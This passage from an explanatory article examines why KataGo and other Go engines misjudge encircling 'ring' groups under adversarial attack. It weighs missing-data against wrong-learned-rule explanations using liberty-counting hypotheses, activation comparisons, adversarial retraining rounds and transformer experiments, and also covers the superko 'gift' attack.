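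The adversary's falling win rate can also overstate how much search improves the victim's judgment. The adversary usually simulates a victim without search, so its predictions get worse as the real victim searches more. In each of ten games that it lost, it had built a ring or something close to one. In four of them it could have captured the ring but gave the victim time to save it, sometimes because it failed to predict that the victim would defend. Tests on fixed positions avoid this problem, although there were only 21 of them.

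With unlimited search, KataGo would find the right move in any position, but its choice of move does not always improve steadily with more search. In one of the ten positions above, its first choice was correct at 50,000 visits, inconclusive at 100,000 and correct again at 250,000.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show how averaging can make deeper search worse. In the harshest of their artificial games, a player in a winning position has exactly one winning move. If there are two moves per turn, the player is winning in all the positions one reply after the right move, and in half of those one reply after the wrong move. Three moves later, the player is winning in 37.5% of the positions that follow the right move and 31.25% of those that follow the wrong one. Averaging over many deep positions therefore makes the two moves harder to tell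 apart, even if the search evaluates every position perfectly. The proof assumes that the search explores almost evenly. KataGo's search does not, so the proof shows a possible failure but does not explain the cyclic attack.

Tree search had trouble with short tactical traps even before engines used learned value functions. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that "soft traps", which tree search can fall into, are common even in grandmaster chess.

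### Value head, policy head or passing rule

The highest win rates, 99.9% for the pass attack and 100% for the cyclic attack, are the weakest evidence about the value head because KataGo was playing without search. In that setting it chooses moves from its policy head and the value estimate has no influence, so these rates measure failures of the policy head. The value head's recorded estimates were also wrong in the pass attack, but the patch shows that KataGo lost those games because it passed. The scoring rule also contributed, since human players would have counted most of the final boards as wins for KataGo.

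The patch created a weakness that comes from neither head. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so neither should play there. In one example, the unpatched engine passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched engine had to play into the standoff and lost by 25.5. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary that consistently beat the patched engine this way but lost to the unpatched one.

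The cyclic attack's wins against engines searching millions of visits are much better evidence of wrong values, because a long search depends mainly on the value head. But they don't show that the value head alone is at fault, because the policy head affects how soon the search tries the attacking moves.

The researchers found more direct evidence by having the network evaluate pairs of nearly identical boards, without search or move choice. In two of the pairs, changing the colour of one or two stones broke the ring but had little or no effect on its safety, the best next move or the score. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

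A victim's playing habits can also protect it even if it evaluates positions poorly. As the adversary trained, it got better at beating stronger KataGo networks but worse at beating one early network. An expert who reviewed the games found no sign that the early network evaluated the threatened groups more accurately. It played more defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save a group.

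A swap like the one Boige and colleagues made in Connect Four could separate the contributions of KataGo's policy and value heads. It would keep the policy head and search but give the search accurate values for positions with rings. If the attack then failed at ordinary search levels, wrong values would be the main reason it works now. If it still worked, the policy head would be keeping the search from examining the attacking moves.

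## Missing data or a wrong learned rule

There are two main explanations for why KataGo's network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe. The missing-data explanation is that self-play produced so few of these rings that training did little to determine the network's output for them. The wrong-rule explanation is that the network learned a rule for judging groups that is right for common shapes but wrong for rings.

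Both can be true, because one is about the training data and the other is about what the network computes. Taken alone, though, they lead to different predictions:

| Test | If data is simply missing | If the network applies a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare engines trained separately | The errors vary from engine to engine | Engines that learned the same rule make the same error |
| Break the ring but leave the fight unchanged | The error remains if the new board is just as unusual | The error disappears |
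| Train on some kinds of ring | Estimates improve for similar rings | Estimates improve for all rings once a better rule replaces the old one |
| Change the network's design | The error remains, because the data has the same gap | The error may disappear if the old design favoured the rule |

### Counting the same liberties twice

In 2023, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, proposed a specific rule that would produce the error. KataGo's network was convolutional at the time. Apart from some board-wide summaries, each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring points, so anything that depends on distant stones has to travel across the board over many layers. Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties roughly like this:

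1. At each stone, it records the liberties next to that stone.
2. In each layer, it passes running totals along the connected stones, with a separate total for each direction.
3. When a total reaches the next stone, the network adds that stone's liberties and passes the result on in the same direction.
4. At any stone, the count for the whole group is the stone's own liberties plus the totals arriving from every side.

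This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, each liberty arrives from both directions, and the totals can keep circulating. The totals don't record where the liberties came from, so the network counts the same ones again.

Suppose a group has 20 stones and five liberties, one next to every fourth stone. The table follows the count at a stone near the middle that has no liberties of its own:

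| Layers | Stones in an open line | Stones in a closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 |

If the stones attacking the ring have seven liberties, the ring should lose the race. But a count of 10 or 20 liberties for the ring makes it look like an easy winner.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape and it appears constantly in the training data. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A rule that handled large rings correctly would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, but it would rarely help. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

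However, as Wang and colleagues note, a hard-coded routine supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts as an input. In the version that Wu described in 2020, this input marks only stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network must still work out larger counts itself. That may partly explain why KataGo's estimate often collapses only shortly before the capture. Training the network with the full count for every group would test the miscounting hypothesis directly. If the network still overrated doomed rings, miscounting would not be the main problem.

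### Breaking the ring

A critic of the hypothesis objected that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his view, and gave three example boards. In one, a ring of stones encloses an enemy group, and KataGo evaluates the position incorrectly. In the other two, the enemy group still cannot escape, but the stones around it do not form a closed loop, and KataGo evaluates the position correctly. The pattern was the same whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside, so the error depends on the closed loop rather than the location of the liberties.

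This result is consistent with missing data if closed rings are rare in the data and broken ones are common. Missing data less readily explains why the error makes rings look too safe rather than too weak. Selection explains part of this, since an attacker looks for positions that KataGo overrates. Wu's rule gives another reason, because counting liberties twice can only raise the total.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activations on their pairs of nearly identical boards. Each main layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. When they broke a doomed ring, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels stood out when the ring was alive, but less strongly. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such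 effect.

These channels seem to respond specifically to rings, but nobody has worked out what they calculate. It could be liberty counts or something else. The channels may also reflect an error that begins in earlier layers.

Wang and colleagues show a position in which KataGo makes the same error with a ring that is missing one stone. A count passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap. Go players regard stones as connected if the opponent cannot separate them, and the network may have learned to do the same.

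### The same error in other engines

Wu tested three other engines, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, by entering positions by hand and reading their policy and value predictions. All three badly misjudged rings in the same way as KataGo. Their developers had built them separately, following the AlphaZero design.

The attacker trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, according to Wang and colleagues. A program that plays at novice level would normally win none. The attacker had never trained against either engine and predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Wu thought an attacker trained directly against them would probably win consistently. Ring attacks have also beaten Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack project's website.

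These engines share the same error, which counts against the simplest form of the missing-data explanation, because errors that came only from random starting weights would differ between engines. But the engines probably all have the same gap in their data, and networks can extrapolate from similar data in the same wrong direction. The engines also all use convolutional networks and train by self-play, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters.

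### Adding rings to self-play

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where a ring attack was already under way. He picked these positions by hand from the attacker's games and spent hours adding variants in which the same group had a different number of liberties or different eyes, so that the network could not succeed by treating every ring alike. As Go players found other kinds of ring, he added positions with those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

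Two months later, Wu reported that KataGo's policy and value predictions had changed dramatically for many of these positions. The predictions were still improving from one network to the next, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn. He reasoned that if such a small share of games could have this effect, rings must have been much rarer before.

Before the change, the original attacker won every game against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. By May 2023, it won only 5.9% of its games against a KataGo network under the same conditions. KataGo networks of several sizes and designs improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data. We would expect this kind of improvement if missing data caused the errors.

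The improvement did not extend to all rings. Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker against the new networks for 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for one day). It then won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes the retrained attacker's strategy as the same kind of attack with the ring at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The change lowered the attacker's win rate against the 2022 network from 97% to 56%.

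Later KataGo networks had more training on rings, but new attackers beat them as well:

| KataGo network | Time since the first ring positions | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | Ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Ring around a new inside shape | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
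| December 2023 | 1 year | Gift attack, without a ring | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

The compute shares come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. In February 2024, before the attack with the larger ring succeeded, Wu added positions from both December 2023 attacks to the training data.

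Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had reproduced the original attack, also learned the newer ones. *Positional adversarial training* reports that he failed more than 20 times before the new inside shape worked against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The larger ring worked at 4,096 visits after only two failures. Training on rings therefore made one kind of attack hard for a human to carry out but left another fairly easy.

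Training on rings seems to have altered the network's response to rings in particular, at least on the one board tested. Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of KataGo on a board with a ring. The two versions trained on rings differed much more from the 2022 network than the others did, even though the steps between versions were about equal. In layer 26, the difference was concentrated in the same channels that changed when they broke the ring.

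Neither explanation, in its simplest form, fits these results. If the network had replaced its old rule with a correct one, moving the ring or changing the shape inside it should have mattered less. But the rapid early progress shows that the network could learn to evaluate many rings correctly once it had examples.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

A few tenths of a percent of games might be too few. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a defence that used a much larger share. The researchers started from the 2022 network and trained it against the attacker, then retrained the attacker against the improved engine, and repeated this for nine rounds. 18% of the engine's training games were against the current attacker and the rest were self-play, so rings were no longer rare in its data.

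At 256 visits, each version of the engine soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on, though rarely all of them. With at least 16 visits, it also generally beat the attackers from earlier rounds, since its training data still included games against them. The engine was therefore not forgetting old defences as it learned new ones.

Each new attacker still aimed at a ring but changed the details, especially the attacker's own group inside it. That group was small and alive in the first round, very large in the second, and contained ko fights in the seventh and eighth. The last attacker settled on a diamond of four stones. A human player who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inside group in time, but the engine had to learn to beat them largely one by one.

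The researchers then tested the final engine, from January 2024, against the last attacker and two others that had never met the intermediate versions:

| Attacker | Share of the engine's total compute | Win rate at lower search | Win rate at higher search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| Leaves many stones open to capture | 5% | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
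| Passes on its first few moves | 9% | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 |

All three attackers used rings. The defence helped, because two of them almost never beat the defended network at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at that level. But the defended network was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits.

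This experiment separates the amount of data from its variety. The engine trained on many rings, but each round's attacker mostly used one kind. The missing-data explanation can hold only if every new kind of ring counts as missing data. The explanation is then partly about the network, because whether an old example helps with a new ring depends on the rule the network learned from it.

Adding more variety to the training would take a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The variations can also be unexpected. *Iterated adversarial training* describes an attacker that begins by passing, which it can do as Black only because a default KataGo setting stops the engine from passing in reply and winning at once. Turning that setting off defeats the attack, but the researchers expected that a retrained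 attacker would find another.

### An engine without convolutions

Wu's hypothesis depends on the network passing information from neighbour to neighbour. A vision transformer does not have this limit, because it divides the board into small patches and each layer can combine information from any of them. In *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the work, the research organisation FAR.AI explains that this is why its researchers thought a transformer might cope better with rings.

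The researchers had already tried convolutional networks that look at a larger area in each layer, and the problem had not improved. But those networks learned from KataGo's existing games, so they could have picked up its mistakes. For the new test, the researchers trained a 16-layer transformer only on games that transformer networks played against themselves. This took 563 GPU-days. At 65,536 visits, the resulting engine won two of three games against professionals.

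The transformer engine was still vulnerable to rings. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits with no retraining. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the engine is probably stronger than any human. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at that level. The transformer misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11 × 11 board at 512 visits too, so the length of the ring on a full-size board is not the only problem.

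For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The attacker trained against the transformer also beat this network easily. Both engines became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as they became stronger. At a given strength, the transformer may have been slightly harder to beat with the original attack.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. It suggests that self-play is a likely remaining cause, since an engine that plays only itself may stop exploring once it has a way of judging groups that works in its own games. The experiment shows that the error can arise without convolutions, but convolutions may still contribute to it. In 2024, another team built a network that combined convolutional and transformer layers. It did better than a similar convolutional network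 on a set of ring positions, although it still made mistakes. The 16-layer transformer was also fairly small, and a much deeper one might do better.

The result weakens the details of Wu's hypothesis more than its general idea. A transformer could learn a different shortcut that also fails on rings, because its self-play games do just as little to teach it a better rule. Wu had said in 2023 that he did not know whether a transformer would have less of a problem.

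KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here* (2026), an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks give much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Greater strength in ordinary games does not show that they judge rings better, because the 2024 transformer became more vulnerable as it became stronger.

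### The gift attack

The attack that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits does not use a ring. It depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a group inside KataGo's territory that has one eye and should die.
2. KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the attacker capture two of its stones.
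3. KataGo would normally take one stone back immediately, but that would repeat an earlier position, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. The attacker uses the extra turn to make a second eye, and the group is safe.

In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and kept making similar offers. One at move 344 brought a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 turned the game in the attacker's favour.

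In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the commenter gwern suggested that this looked like a horizon problem: the disaster was too many moves away for the network to detect, and the search rarely explored the moves leading to it. Wu disagreed. The whole sequence takes only two or three moves, and neither the policy head nor the value head detects the danger. Because the sequence is so short, extra search corrects this error more easily than the misjudgment of rings.

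Wu's best guess was that the network had overgeneralised. The attacker's shape is fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in an order that makes the superko rule irrelevant. When Wu changed the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change. The network had apparently learned that the shape is harmless, which is nearly always true, but had not learned the exception.

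KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its inputs marks moves that those rules currently forbid. That input is of limited help here, because the relevant ban arises only after KataGo has offered the two stones and the attacker has captured them.

Ignoring the superko rule explains why the gift looks harmless to KataGo, but not why KataGo offers it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the rule. KataGo may offer it because it is so far ahead that many moves appear to win equally well. Pelrine reproduced the attack only against KataGo without search. At 256 and 512 visits he could build the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attacker also has to balance the value of moves elsewhere on the board, which is difficult for a human to learn.

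The gift attack is a clearer case of a wrong learned rule than the ring attack, because its local shape appears in the training data. The data has too few examples in which the superko rule changes the result.

### Why training does not produce the better rule

Rarity can explain why a network keeps a wrong rule. Suppose its training games contain four kinds of ring. The network could learn a general rule for rings, or keep its old rule and learn four exceptions. Both would fit the training data equally well, so the training error does not favor the general rule. The two would differ only on a fifth kind of ring, which an attacker will look for.

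Adding data works better when the set of difficult positions is limited. Many Go engines were weak in the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence in one corner. Wu largely solved this for KataGo by adding a large collection of the sequence's variations to the training positions. KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from various unusual positions. The 2024 transformer engine was trained without this collection, and in its only loss to a professional it fell behind in this opening. It won the rematch, in which the professional agreed to avoid the sequence. Missing data is probably enough to explain that weakness.

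Rings are harder to cover because their features can combine in many ways. Wu listed about ten that can affect the fight, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, whether the group inside can live, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is a ko. Even eight features with three possibilities each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly. Wu thinks the network does not transfer enough of what it learns from ordinary fights to fights involving rings.

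Under this combined explanation, the network's rule determines which positions it misjudges and in which direction, while the shortage of varied examples determines whether training corrects the rule. The evidence for this explanation is stronger than the evidence that the rule involves counting liberties. Results from edited boards, several engines and repeated retraining all support a rule that fails on rings, but no experiment has yet identified the calculation inside the network.

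The two parts also suggest different remedies. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, which would fill the gaps in the data, and finding training methods that generalise better from a few attacks, which would reduce the need to fill every gap. KataGo's developers used another approach for ladders, long chases across the board that engines often misread. They wrote a separate program to work out whether a ladder succeeds and gave its answer to the network as an input. This approach works only when someone has already found the weakness and knows how to calculate the right answer.
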